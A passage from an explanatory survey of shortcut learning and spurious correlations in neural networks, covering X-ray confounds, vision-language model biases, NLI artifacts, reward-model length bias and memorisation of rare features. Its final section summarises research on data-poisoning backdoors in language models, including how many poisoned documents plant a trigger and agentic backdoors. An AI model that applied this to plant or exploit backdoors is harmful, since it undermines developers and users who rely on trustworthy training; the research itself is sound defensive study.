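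The researchers measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a random sick patient a higher score than a random healthy one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. The pneumonia model had an AUC of 0.93 on new X-rays from the same two hospital systems but 0.82 on X-rays from a third. Ranking patients by hospital system alone gave an AUC of 0.86 on the first two. To isolate the effect of this cue, the researchers resampled the training data to make pneumonia equally common in both systems or ten times as common in one. The tenfold imbalance improved the AUC on the hospitals in the training data but not on the third system.

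Models for detecting COVID-19 had the same problem, because many early datasets took their positive and negative X-rays from different sources. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that the models' AUC fell from above 0.99 on X-rays from the original sources to below 0.8 on X-rays from other sources. A second network, trained to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa, altered the text markers and the position of the patient's shoulders as well as the lungs. Swapping the markers between X-rays also changed the predictions.

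A drop in performance at a new hospital is weaker evidence by itself, because patients and equipment differ there in many ways at once. The resampling and marker swaps are stronger evidence because each changes mainly one thing. The problem has persisted since these early networks, and *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) lists links between diseases and particular scanners or imaging protocols as a practical concern for vision-language models.

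### Vision-language models in unusual scenes

A *vision-language model* takes images and text as input and answers in text. Usually, only the developer can count how often two features occur together in its training data, so other researchers can't define groups as they do for Waterbirds. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) instead searched 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had got wrong for errors with a plausible spurious cause, such as an open umbrella that suggests rain on a sunny day. For each such error, they generated ten images with the misleading feature and ten without it, keeping the correct answer the same. They kept 124 cases in which the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points or more.

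OpenAI's o3 answered 50.0% of questions correctly on the images with the misleading feature, compared with 85.5% on ordinary questions from the same sources. Random guessing would get 40.7%. GPT-4o scored 15.3% on the 124 original photographs, but this is less informative than o3's result because the researchers had selected those photographs from GPT-4o's errors. o3 was not used to choose the cases, though the ordinary questions were different questions and may have been easier.

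Another approach is to keep the image and change the question. In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) first asked GPT-5 fifty questions about objects that matched their scenes, such as whether a baseball field had a bat in it, and GPT-5 got all of them right. They then asked about the same images, choosing objects that were present but out of place or absent but expected. GPT-5's macro F1, a score that averages performance on the "yes" and "no" questions, fell from 100 to 60.8. This drop probably overstates the effect of the scene, because the objects also changed, and a distant vehicle may be harder to see than a bat.

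Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, came closer to changing only the feature being tested. They edited images to show a peacock with three legs, an animal in the wrong colour or a diamond-shaped stop sign. To keep image quality the same, they produced the typical images with the same image generator. Models often answered that the three-legged peacock had two legs. The kind of animal is a spurious feature here, because the question is about the legs in the picture.

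Qwen3-VL 32B was 47.4 points less accurate on unusual images than on typical ones when asked which way an object was facing, and 42.0 points less accurate when asked about the position of one object relative to another. When the researchers replaced the image with a short caption that named the object but not its direction, the model chose the correct direction for 42.1% of the typical examples and 2.7% of the unusual ones. Random guessing among the six options would give 16.7%. The model was evidently strongly biased toward typical directions even without the image.

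To find out whether these expectations caused the errors, Wang and colleagues looked for image patches whose internal representations corresponded to words like "peacock" and blocked the model from using those patches. This raised the accuracy of Google's Gemma-4 31B at counting legs from 40.9% to 58.8%. Blocking the same number of random patches helped less on all five tasks, so the benefit depended on which patches they blocked.

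A vision-language model can report an object that isn't in the image. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) names spurious correlations between objects and their usual backgrounds as an important cause of such errors.

Scenes can change how a model reads text. Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *When VLMs Trust Context*, generated 781 images, each containing a misspelt word that the scene made easy to guess, such as "ieopard" on a sign beside a leopard. They asked models to return only the text inside a red box. All 15 models sometimes gave the normal spelling instead, at rates between 8.5% and 58.5%. GPT-5.5 did so 19.5% of the time. The researchers then greyed out everything outside the box, leaving the text unchanged.

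| Model | Exact reading, scene visible | Exact reading, scene grey | Expected word instead, scene visible | Expected word instead, scene grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 67.4% | 84.3% | 29.6% | 11.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 89.8% | 96.9% | 9.0% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.0% | 96.8% | 12.2% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B Thinking | 47.5% | 67.9% | 44.4% | 24.3% |

The models could read many of these words correctly but misread them when the scene suggested another spelling. They still made some substitutions without the scene, perhaps because "leopard" is a far more likely word than "ieopard" in any context. These rates come from images built to cause conflict, so they don't measure how often models misread ordinary signs.

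### Judging a sentence pair from half of it

The task in MultiNLI is *natural language inference*, which means judging how a second sentence relates to a first. The second sentence alone should not be enough to do this. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier using only the second sentence. It was right 67% of the time on SNLI, an older dataset for the same task, and 53% of the time on MultiNLI. Always choosing the most common label would give about 35%.

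The classifier benefited from the habits of the people who wrote the sentences. Besides using negation words in contradictions, they tended to write a sentence that followed from the first by making the first one vaguer, for example by replacing "dog" with "animal". When the new sentence had to neither follow from the first nor contradict it, they often added a purpose or a reason.

A test like this shows that a dataset contains a shortcut, but not that a model given both sentences uses it. Gururangan and colleagues therefore split the SNLI test set by whether the one-sentence classifier had been right. One of the best models of the time, which read both sentences, scored 93.4% on the pairs the classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest. This suggests that the model relied on the same word patterns, although the pairs the classifier got wrong may also be more difficult.

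New datasets still have the problem to varying degrees. *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026) tests three Hebrew datasets in the same way. Classifiers that saw only the second sentence scored between 40.7% and 57.8%, where chance is 33.3%. The lowest scores were on a new dataset whose creators made contradictions by editing sentences that followed from the first, for instance by swapping a name or a number. Sentences with these two labels therefore share most of their wording, which gives the classifier fewer cues to the label.

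### The HANS test of word overlap

Another shortcut requires both sentences but no understanding of them. When every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, the second usually follows in MultiNLI. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test called HANS in which this rule fails half the time. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) gives a typical pair:

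- First sentence: "The judge and the president advised the scientist."
- Second sentence: "The scientist advised the judge."

The second sentence, "The scientist advised the judge", uses only words from the first but doesn't follow from it, because it reverses who advised whom. "The judge advised the scientist" uses the same words and does follow. A model that only checks for word overlap gives the same answer to both.

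HANS also includes two narrower versions of the rule. In one, the second sentence is an unbroken stretch of the first, as when "The president smiled" is taken from "The judge near the president smiled". In the other, it is a complete grammatical unit of the first, as when "The judge slept" is taken from "If the judge slept, the president left". HANS has only two labels, "follows" and "does not follow", so *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) counts a model's answers of "contradiction" and "neither" as "does not follow".

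McCoy and colleagues trained BERT, a 2018 language model, on MultiNLI, and it did well on new sentence pairs from that dataset. On HANS, it was almost always right when the second sentence follows from the first. When the second sentence does not follow, it scored far below the 50% that guessing would give, because it consistently chose the answer that the word overlap between the sentences suggests.

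Word overlap still predicts labels in recent data. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, includes a test of a rule that uses no language model. The rule labels the sentence pairs with the most overlap as "follows", those in the middle as contradictions and those with the least as neither. Its F1 score was 57.0% on the unfiltered data, 54.1% on the normal version after filtering and 39.7% on the hard version.

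*Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025), which includes results for Qwen2.5-72B, reports that large language models also tend to do worse when the two sentences share fewer words. Pairs with less overlap also tended to have longer sentences, so this comparison doesn't isolate overlap as HANS does.

### Shortcuts from the prompt

A language model can pick up a spurious correlation without any change to its weights, from the few solved examples that users often put in the prompt to show it what to do. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) added a trigger, such as an irrelevant word, to the prompt examples with one particular label. When they put the trigger into test inputs with a different label, accuracy fell. Larger models were more likely to use the trigger.

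The labels can also provide a shortcut. If most examples in the prompt have the answer "4", a model may answer "4" to the next question as well. Wang and colleagues avoided this by balancing the answers in their prompts. Sixteen solved examples, such as a dog with five legs and the answer "5", then raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL 235B by 27.2 points on unusual images and 2.9 points on typical ones. Prompt examples can therefore create a shortcut or weaken one, depending on whether the correlation holds within them.

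A single word in the prompt can change a language model's accuracy because of the text it appeared with in training. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) studies *base models*, which have learned only to continue text. In the training data for Olmo, one such model, many worked solutions start with "Okay" or "Alright", and putting such a word in the prompt makes the model better at maths problems. The researchers replaced "Alright" with "Duck" throughout the training data and trained again. "Duck" in the prompt then worked nearly as well as "Alright". In another version, they also added "Alright" to flashcards with one-letter answers. "Alright" in the prompt then lowered accuracy below the level with no cue word, while "Duck" still helped.

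Editing the training data like this gives unusually strong evidence, because the effect changed with the word's associations while the maths problems stayed the same. Similarly, *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) reports that language models trained by reinforcement learning (practising and receiving rewards) can learn to call tools such as a search engine because of an irrelevant cue in the request.

### Length and formatting in reward models

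A *reward model* scores a chatbot's answers during training. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers where people have marked the one they prefer. People often prefer longer answers because these tend to contain more information, so length predicts which answer is marked even when the extra words add nothing.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested how much of the benefit of reinforcement learning from human feedback came from answer length. They replaced the reward model with a score based only on length, and training with this score reproduced most of the improvement from the original reward model. They measured improvement using preferences between answers, which may also have favoured length.

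*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) separates style from correctness. It contains right and wrong answers to the same questions, each written as a short reply, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with formatting such as headings and lists. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the best reward models of the time, preferred the right answer 89.0% of the time when that answer had the more elaborate style, 74.7% when both answers had the same style, and 46.6%, slightly below chance, when the wrong answer was more elaborate.

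This failure has since become much smaller. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports an average accuracy of 96.0% over the three conditions, compared with 70.1% for the older model. Accuracy in the hardest condition must therefore be at least 88%, since neither of the other two can exceed 100%.

A reward model that does well on RM-Bench, where it chooses between a right and a wrong answer, can still favour padding when neither answer contains a factual error. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested models on pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, list-like structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. The models preferred the answer with more of the feature in over 60% of cases, and their choices disagreed with human preferences about 40% of the time.

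### The effect of scale

Texture bias is an old failure that has clearly shrunk. Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues (2023) report in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* that their largest image model chose shape over texture 87% of the time, four times as often as the ResNet-50. Xiao and colleagues had already found that more accurate networks tended to depend less on image backgrounds.

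Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, found that pretrained models did better on tests of the word-overlap shortcut, such as HANS, because they could generalise from a small number of minority examples in the training data, where the shortcut fails. When such examples were scarce, these models did as badly as models trained from scratch.

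In the experiments with misspelt signs, model size changed the kind of error more than the number of errors. The standard version of Qwen3-VL read about 61 to 62% of the signs exactly at all three sizes that Cheng and colleagues tested. The share of signs for which it substituted the expected word rose from 19.5% at 8 billion parameters to 32.4% at 235 billion, while other errors, mostly near misses in spelling, fell from 18.3% to 6.4%. The larger models seemed to guess from the scene in cases where the smaller ones misread the sign.

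The experiments with unusual animals suggest why increasing model size alone doesn't solve the problem. Sixteen prompt examples raised accuracy on unusual images by 15.1 points for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, and by more for the largest version. The gains were smaller and less specific to unusual images for the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions. Wang and colleagues conclude that large models often have the necessary visual ability but answer from learned expectations unless something in the prompt discourages it. Examples did not reliably help where the ability was weak. Models still had trouble counting between 8 and 16 plain shapes, a task in which learned expectations could not mislead them.

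A model's general ability also poorly predicts how well it handles objects out of context. On the full ORIC benchmark of 2,000 questions, GPT-5 scored 78.6, while Qwen3-VL-8B, a fairly small open model, scored 79.6.

### Reliance on a cue or an unfamiliar input

Most of these tests infer reliance on a shortcut from a drop in accuracy, but accuracy can drop for other reasons. A pasted duck may have jagged edges, an unusual photograph may show the animal from behind, or the new examples may be harder. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) raises this objection to CounterAnimals, a benchmark that sorts animal photographs into an easy set and a hard set with less typical backgrounds. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy set and 46.6% of the hard set, but the backgrounds may not account for all of the difference.

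To check whether the background caused CLIP's errors, Agarwal and colleagues blocked groups of image patches one at a time and measured how much each group contributed to CLIP's answer. They attributed an error to the background if the important patches were mostly outside the animal. The rate of such errors was almost the same in both sets, at 6.23% and 7.26%. In many of the other errors, CLIP confused similar species, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

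This is good evidence that the accuracy gap does not measure background reliance. The patch results may still understate the background's influence. If CLIP is almost evenly split between jaguar and cheetah, grassland could change its answer even though most of the important patches are on the animal. When the same researchers used an image editor to place objects on 20 different kinds of background, CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.8 points on average. The drop was above 50 points for some classes and close to zero for others. Part of the drop could come from the editing.

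Researchers can tell these explanations apart by making the same edit without breaking the correlation. Suppose a network classifies 90% of the original photographs correctly. When researchers cut out each animal and paste it onto a different photograph of its usual background, accuracy falls to 84%. When they paste it onto an unusual background, accuracy falls to 70%. The cutting and pasting accounts for 6 points of the drop and the change in the type of background for 14. Without the test on usual backgrounds, all 20 points would look like reliance on the background. *Noise or Signal* includes this control by comparing backgrounds from the same class with backgrounds taken at random. Wang and colleagues used the same idea when they regenerated their typical images.

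An animal pasted into an unusual place may also be a combination that the network has never seen. Unfamiliarity alone would not explain why models reading misspelt signs improved when everything around the text was turned grey, since this made the images even stranger. The grey mask also removed distracting objects and other text, so Cheng and colleagues ran a stricter test with 150 pairs of images. Each pair showed the same patch of text in two scenes, one that supported the normal spelling and one that encouraged exact copying. Eleven models substituted the expected word in 11.2% of the images with scenes that supported the normal spelling and 6.9% of those with scenes that encouraged copying, a smaller effect than the grey-mask test had suggested.

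Unedited photographs provide another check because they have no pasted edges. Zlotnikov and colleagues ranked 36,335 objects in ordinary photographs by how often each kind of object occurs in that kind of scene, and they found the same pattern of missed objects as in their edited images. Objects in unusual places may also be smaller or partly hidden, which could make them harder to detect. The edited images avoid this problem because they show the same object on every background.

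A similar problem occurs in regression, where a model predicts a number instead of a class. Xu, Li and colleagues (*Shortcut to Nowhere*, 2026) trained a network to estimate people's ages from photographs in which some combinations of age and race were rare or missing. The average error was 4.3 years for combinations with more than 100 training examples and 9.8 years for those with none. They found similar increases when predicting temperature, poverty and the running time of computer programs. The missing combinations could also contain more extreme ages, which are hard to estimate for any group, so the increase alone does not prove that the network used race.

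Researchers who can train a model themselves can find out whether it relies on a spurious correlation by training a second model on data without that correlation and giving both the same test. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) did this with sound recordings in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*. They trained one classifier to recognise birds from clips that also had wind in them, and another from clips without wind. They then tested both on bird clips with and without wind, and repeated the experiment for four other pairs of sounds. They measured recall as the average of the share of target clips and the share of other clips that a classifier got right.

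The table shows how much recall falls when the companion sound is missing from the test clips. A negative number means recall went up. Subtracting the second column of falls from the first removes the part due to the clips themselves being harder or easier.

| Target and companion sound | Fall, trained with companion | Fall, trained without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid, female speech | 0.268 | 0.000 | 0.268 |
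| Applause, laughter | 0.075 | −0.098 | 0.173 |
| Car, male speech | 0.130 | 0.006 | 0.124 |
| Bird, wind | 0.176 | 0.083 | 0.093 |
| Dog, clock | −0.006 | −0.035 | 0.029 |

Clip difficulty accounts for nearly half of the apparent reliance on wind, because the bird clips without wind were harder even for the classifier that had never learned to associate birds with wind. For applause, the clips without laughter were easier, which hid more than half of the reliance on laughter. The individual recall figures have margins of error of about 0.04 to 0.08, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

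Outsiders can't retrain a model like GPT-5.5 on data that lacks a particular correlation, so they have to rely on matched edits and on checking whether the model's wrong answers are the ones the spurious feature would predict.

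## Features learned from one or a few training examples

Word overlap, answer length and the backgrounds in Waterbirds are all common in training data, so networks have many chances to learn them. A network can also learn a feature from a single example. *Stolen Memories* (Leino and Fredrikson, 2019) describes the best-known case, a face-recognition network whose training data included a photograph of Tony Blair with a pink background. The paper highlights the parts of each image that most influenced the network's answer. The network relied mostly on Blair's face in three new photographs of him, but on the pink background in the training photograph. It labelled the training photograph correctly, so its accuracy did not reveal the problem.

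This is evidence that the network used the background in a picture it had trained on. It doesn't show that the network would mistake a stranger in front of a pink wall for Blair, although Yang and colleagues later described the case that way. To find out whether a rare feature affects predictions on other inputs, researchers have to add it to those inputs and see how the predictions change.

### Patterns in a few training images

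Yang and colleagues ran this test on three datasets of small images: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothes) and CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles). They picked one class, such as the digit zero, and added the same pattern to some of its training images. They varied the number of images with the pattern from 1 to 5,000 (1,000 for CIFAR-10), out of training sets of 50,000 or 60,000. They tried seven patterns: three small marks, three strengths of random noise covering the whole image, and one that resembled the core feature of another class. They generated each noise pattern once and reused it, so a network could learn to recognise it.

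After training, they added the pattern to test images and calculated a *spurious score*:

spurious score = share of test images *x* for which P(*c* | *x* with pattern) − P(*c* | *x*) > ε

Here *c* is the class whose training images had the pattern. The threshold ε is 1 divided by the number of classes, or 0.1 for all three datasets. For example, if the pattern raises the probability of "zero" by more than 0.1 on 1,500 of 10,000 test digits, the score is 0.15. Strong noise can disrupt a network that was not trained on it, so the researchers also measured the score for networks trained without the pattern.

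With the strongest noise, the score rose significantly between zero and three training examples on all three datasets, for both classes reported in detail. In some cases, one image out of 60,000 was enough. However, training lasted 70 epochs (passes through the data), so the network saw that image 70 times.

The result depends heavily on the pattern. On CIFAR-10, the distance between an image's pixel values before and after the change was about 28 times as large for the strongest noise as for the smallest mark. Across the seven patterns, this distance had a correlation of 0.84 to 0.98 with the average spurious score. A name in the corner of an X-ray is much more like a small mark than like noise over the whole picture, so the finding that one to three examples are enough may not apply to it.

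The type of network also matters. Simple fully connected networks learned a small mark from fewer than 100 examples, and a small convolutional network needed slightly more. Yang and colleagues trained larger convolutional networks (several ResNets and a VGG16) on CIFAR-10, and these did not learn the small mark. More parameters did not make a network more vulnerable. VGG16, with 134 million parameters, was slightly less affected than ResNet-20, with about 270,000.

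Yang and colleagues suggest that networks learn small patterns more easily if changing a few pixels can change their answers, but their own test suggests the opposite. When they blanked out half of the non-zero pixels in MNIST images, the fully connected networks still gave the correct digit a probability of about 0.9, while the convolutional network's probability fell further. The networks that learned small marks most easily were therefore the least sensitive to missing pixels. The experiment did not measure sensitivity to added pixels, which may be a different property.

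Ordinary test accuracy would not show that a network had learned one of these patterns. It stayed between 97.6% and 98.3% on MNIST and between 87.6% and 89.3% on CIFAR-10, because the test images don't contain the pattern. Yang and colleagues also measured accuracy after adding the pattern to all test images from the other classes. This accuracy was already below ordinary test accuracy for networks trained without the pattern, especially with strong noise, and it began to fall further when around 10 to 100 training examples contained the pattern. One to three examples can therefore noticeably shift a network's probabilities, but it usually takes more examples to change many of its predictions.

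### Natural scenes as rare features

Artificial noise may be unusually easy to learn, so Yang and colleagues also used NICO++, a collection of photographs labelled by object and setting. In each trial, they removed all training photographs with one setting, such as autumn, and then put back a few of one kind of object, such as aeroplanes. They trained a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and counted how often it mistook other objects in autumn scenes for aeroplanes.

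Ten photographs, less than 0.02% of the training data, increased these errors significantly in five of nine trials. Chance alone should produce a significant result in fewer than one trial in nine. When the setting was dim light or grass, 100 photographs had a significant effect in every trial.

In these trials, autumn scenery predicted the label perfectly, because every autumn photograph left in the training set showed an aeroplane. In most real datasets, autumn scenes would include many kinds of object, so the scenery would be a less reliable cue. The result is therefore most relevant to features that occur with only one label, such as a mark left by one faulty scanner.

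### The M score

Hartley and Tsaftaris (2022), in *Measuring Unintended Memorisation of Unique Private Features in Neural Networks*, looked for a way to tell whether a network has memorised a patient's name left on an X-ray by accident. They assumed the tester knows the name and how it would look in the image, but has no access to the training data. This is realistic for many documents. The name on an identity card is private, for instance, but its typeface and position are the same on every card.

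Their measure is called the *M score*. Hartley and colleagues define it in their 2023 paper as the average change in the probability of a label *y* when the feature is added:

M = average over images *x* of [P(*y* | *x* with feature) − P(*y* | *x*)]

The score runs from −1 to 1. It has three versions, depending on what the tester knows:

- **White-box:** the tester has the training data and knows the label of the image that contained the feature. The average is over training images with that label.
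- **Grey-box:** the tester has the training data but not the label, so they calculate M for every label and take the highest value.
- **Black-box:** the tester has neither, so they use images from an unrelated dataset and again take the highest value over all labels.

The black-box score can never be negative. A network's probabilities add up to 1, so a patch that lowers some must raise others, and the highest average change is at least zero. A positive score is therefore not evidence of memorisation by itself. Hartley and colleagues compared the black-box score with the white-box score on ten networks per dataset. The two were correlated on CelebA, but the black-box score was less accurate on CIFAR-10.

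M and the spurious score can lead to different conclusions about the same network. If a name raises the probability of pneumonia by 0.02 on every X-ray, M is 0.02, but the spurious score with a threshold of 0.1 is zero. If the name raises the probability by 0.5 on 4% of X-rays and has no effect on the rest, M is still 0.02, but the spurious score is 0.04. M can detect effects too small to pass the threshold, but it doesn't distinguish a slight change on every X-ray from a large change on a few.

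To test for memorisation, Hartley and colleagues added a small letter A to one training image, or "JOHN" to one chest X-ray. In "two moons", a toy dataset of points in two interlocking crescents, the unique feature was an unusual value of a third coordinate. They trained each network several times with different random seeds and counted the feature as memorised if white-box M was significantly above zero.

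| Dataset | Network | Runs | Runs that memorised the feature | Average M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two moons | Small fully connected network | 1,000 | 65% | 0.51 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Small convolutional network | 10 | 20% | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 100 | 46% | 0.03 |
| CelebA | ResNet-18 | 10 | 80% | 0.01 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | DenseNet-121 | 10 | 60% | 0.007 |

### Small effects and missing controls

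The average M for the three larger image networks is between 0.007 and 0.03. On the X-rays, this means adding "JOHN" raised the probability of the associated diagnosis by less than one percentage point on average, which would rarely change a diagnosis.

A significance test can detect very small effects if it includes enough images. If a network's probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.3, a one-tailed t-test comparing 10,000 images with the feature and 10,000 without it becomes significant at a difference in mean probability of 0.007. The share of runs counted as having memorised the feature therefore depends partly on the size of the test set.

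It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from memorisation. Almost any patch in the corner of an image shifts a network's probabilities slightly, up for some labels and down for others. A network that had never seen the letter A might therefore have a positive M about half the time, and with enough test images most of those positive scores would be significant. The 46% for CIFAR-10 is no higher than that. CelebA had eight positive results out of ten and CheXpert had six, but ten runs are too few to rule out the same explanation. The 2023 score compares images containing the feature only with clean images, so it can't show whether memorisation caused a positive result.

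An earlier version of the score did include a control. Hartley and Tsaftaris (2022), in *Unintended memorisation of unique features in neural networks*, compared the effect of the letter A with the effect of random patches of the same size. They measured each effect with the *KL divergence*, which is zero if two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart:

M = average KL(clean image, image with A) − average KL(clean image, image with random patch)

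Hartley and Tsaftaris also compared the probability of the correct label directly, for 100 training images per dataset. For the MNIST image with the highest score, the average probability of its label was 0.50 with the A and 0.44 with a random patch. For the top CIFAR-10 image, it was 0.72 and 0.66. Some other images had negative scores, and retraining on the same image with a different random seed could turn a positive score negative. Their average KL-based scores include only the images with positive scores, so these averages overstate the effect on a typical image.

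A random patch is an imperfect control, since a network may react more to the sharp lines of a letter than to noise. Yang and colleagues' comparison with networks trained without the pattern avoids this problem, because all the networks are tested on the same images.

The 2022 and 2023 scores can't be compared. With two labels, a rise of 0.1 in the probability of one label always adds 0.1 to the 2023 score. The KL divergence used in 2022 is 0.037 for the same rise if the probability goes from 0.1 to 0.2, and 0.081 if it goes from 0.01 to 0.11. The average of 0.38 for a DenseNet on CIFAR-10 in 2022 therefore doesn't imply more memorisation than the 0.03 for a ResNet-18 in 2023.

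The network's hidden units provide better evidence. In a network trained on MNIST with an A in the corner of one image, Hartley and Tsaftaris found a unit in the last hidden layer that responded to the A but not to random patches. Another unit responded to both, probably because it detected any change in that corner.

They also measured self-influence before and after adding the A, using TracIn, an approximation that needs only one training run. The self-influence of the lowest-scoring MNIST image rose from about 10⁻¹³ to 75,000, and that of the highest-scoring image rose from 66,000 to 75,000. The first image was originally so easy that the network could learn its label from other digits, but adding the A gave it a large effect on its own prediction. This comparison covers only two images, but the change is far larger than the small shift that any patch might cause.

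For the X-rays, Hartley and colleagues made heatmaps of the regions that most affected the prediction. The maps highlighted "JOHN" when the name was present and parts of the body when it was absent. This is consistent with an average M of 0.007, because such heatmaps usually show the relative importance of regions within one image, so the name can be the most important region without changing the diagnosis much.

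Networks seem to memorise single features at least sometimes, but there is only weak evidence that a small feature in one image changes many of a large image network's decisions.

### The rare-concept hypothesis

Hartley and colleagues suggest that a unique feature is easier to memorise when it is the only one of its kind. They call the kind a *concept*. If "JOHN" is written on an X-ray, "JOHN" is the feature and a name written on the image is the concept. If no other X-ray has a name on it, both the feature and the concept are rare. If every X-ray has a different patient's name, "JOHN" is still unique but the concept is common. If they are right, software that removes every name except one could make the remaining name easier to memorise.

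The researchers tested the idea on the two moons dataset. The first two coordinates, *x* and *y*, determine the label, and the third coordinate, *z*, is irrelevant. In one version, *z* was 0 for every training point except one, where it was 1. In the other, they added random noise to *z* for the other points, which made the special point's value less unusual. They trained 500 networks on each version. 82.6% of the networks memorised the special value when *z* was 0 for the other points, compared with 41.4% when there was noise.

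One plausible reason is that the noise gives the network many examples in which *z* changes but the label doesn't depend on it, so the network learns to ignore *z*. When *z* is always 0, ordinary examples leave the weights that connect it to the network at their random starting values. About half of the networks might therefore favour the special point's label at *z* = 1 without any memorisation. Since 82.6% is well above half, chance alone can't explain it. Comparing these networks with ones trained without the special point would show how much of the effect is due to memorisation.

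About 40% of the networks trained on two moons passed the memorisation test after the first epoch, and the share rose later. This is weak evidence that networks memorise the feature so early, because here too random weights could produce a similar figure. Hartley and Tsaftaris provide somewhat better evidence from an MNIST network, where the score that controls for random patches also started to rise early in training.

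The experiments on larger images fit the hypothesis but don't test it. In the X-ray experiment, the researchers covered the same corner of all the other images with a black rectangle, so only "JOHN" ever appeared there. Yang and colleagues likewise removed autumn scenes from every other class. A direct test would keep one "JOHN" in the dataset and vary how many other X-rays have different names.

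### Secrets inserted into text

A language model can memorise a rare phrase together with the words that follow it. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) added one sentence containing a social security number to 5 megabytes of financial news. They trained a language model on this text and stopped before it began to overfit. The model had about 600,000 parameters, too few to store the whole training text, but it completed the number when given the start of the sentence and the first two to four digits.

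To measure weaker memorisation, they defined the *exposure* of a secret. The tester lists every secret that could have been inserted, such as all nine-digit numbers, and ranks them by how likely the model finds them:

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the real one)

There are a billion nine-digit numbers, so a secret ranked first has an exposure of about 30, and one ranked 1,000th has about 20. A secret the model has learned nothing about has a median exposure of 1. In one test, the model gave the inserted number about 15 times the probability of the next most likely number, which differed from it by one digit.

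Exposure compares the inserted secret with others that were just as likely to be chosen. This comparison serves as a built-in control, so exposure avoids the main weakness of the 2023 M score. Researchers can't use exposure directly on an image classifier, because the classifier gives the probability of a label, not the probability that a name appears in the image.

The number of repetitions needed for memorisation varies a lot. In a translation model trained on 100,000 sentence pairs, one copy made the secret 1,000 times as likely as chance, and four copies were enough to make it the most likely candidate. Carlini and colleagues also tested Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails, by training it on a billion sequences of words. One copy had a negligible effect, and even 10,000 copies gave an exposure of only 10, too low for their methods to recover the secret. They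 attribute the low exposure to the amount of data, since Smart Compose is trained on each secret fewer times than a model that goes through a small dataset many times.

How strongly a model memorises a rare example also depends on its training settings. Carlini and colleagues inserted an eight-word secret five times into a large sample of Wikipedia and trained many versions of the same model on it with different settings. The most accurate version memorised the secret so strongly that they could extract it, but others with similar accuracy memorised it much less.

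Exposure is still used for newer language models. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) applies it to fine-tuned models because it can reveal that a model gives the real secret a slightly higher probability than the alternatives, even when the model never outputs the secret.

### Rare phrases that trigger a behaviour

A *backdoor* is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular phrase or mark, called the trigger. Researchers mostly study backdoors as attacks, in which someone plants misleading training data. A backdoor is also an extreme case of a rare spurious correlation, since the trigger has no real connection with the behaviour.

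*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters more for creating a backdoor than their share of the training set. People used to describe the data needed as a share, which suggested that larger models would be safer because they train on more text. The researchers trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and tested whether a rare phrase would make them produce gibberish. A hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

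The number of examples was also the main factor when the backdoor made the model switch from English to German, and when the researchers fine-tuned existing models instead of training new ones. However, continued training on ordinary text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed the earlier data.

A few hundred documents are not enough to teach a model some behaviours. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tests a backdoor for models that act as agents, using a 4-billion-parameter model and 100 billion tokens of text. With 2,500 or 50,000 poisoned documents, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts at the end of training, even though the model had 32 attempts at each. With about 500,000, this rose to 20%. Each result comes from a single training run. This backdoor may have needed more documents than one that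 makes a model produce gibberish because carrying out a task as an agent is a much more complex behaviour, or because this model went through several later stages of training.

More ordinary data can strengthen a rare cue. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on 5,000 examples that linked the name "Michael" to answering in German. The model never answered in German, even when a prompt mentioned Michael. They then added 100,000 examples of the same kind of task that had other names or no name and no link to German. With the added data, the model gave German answers to 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

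Longer training doesn't explain this result. When Clarke and colleagues trained on the 5,000 examples alone for the same number of steps, the rate was still zero. Using 20 times as many linked examples, without the ordinary ones, raised it to 4.0% at most. In their explanation, the name and the task always occurred together in the first dataset, so nothing in it linked German to the name in particular. The ordinary examples showed the same task without the name.

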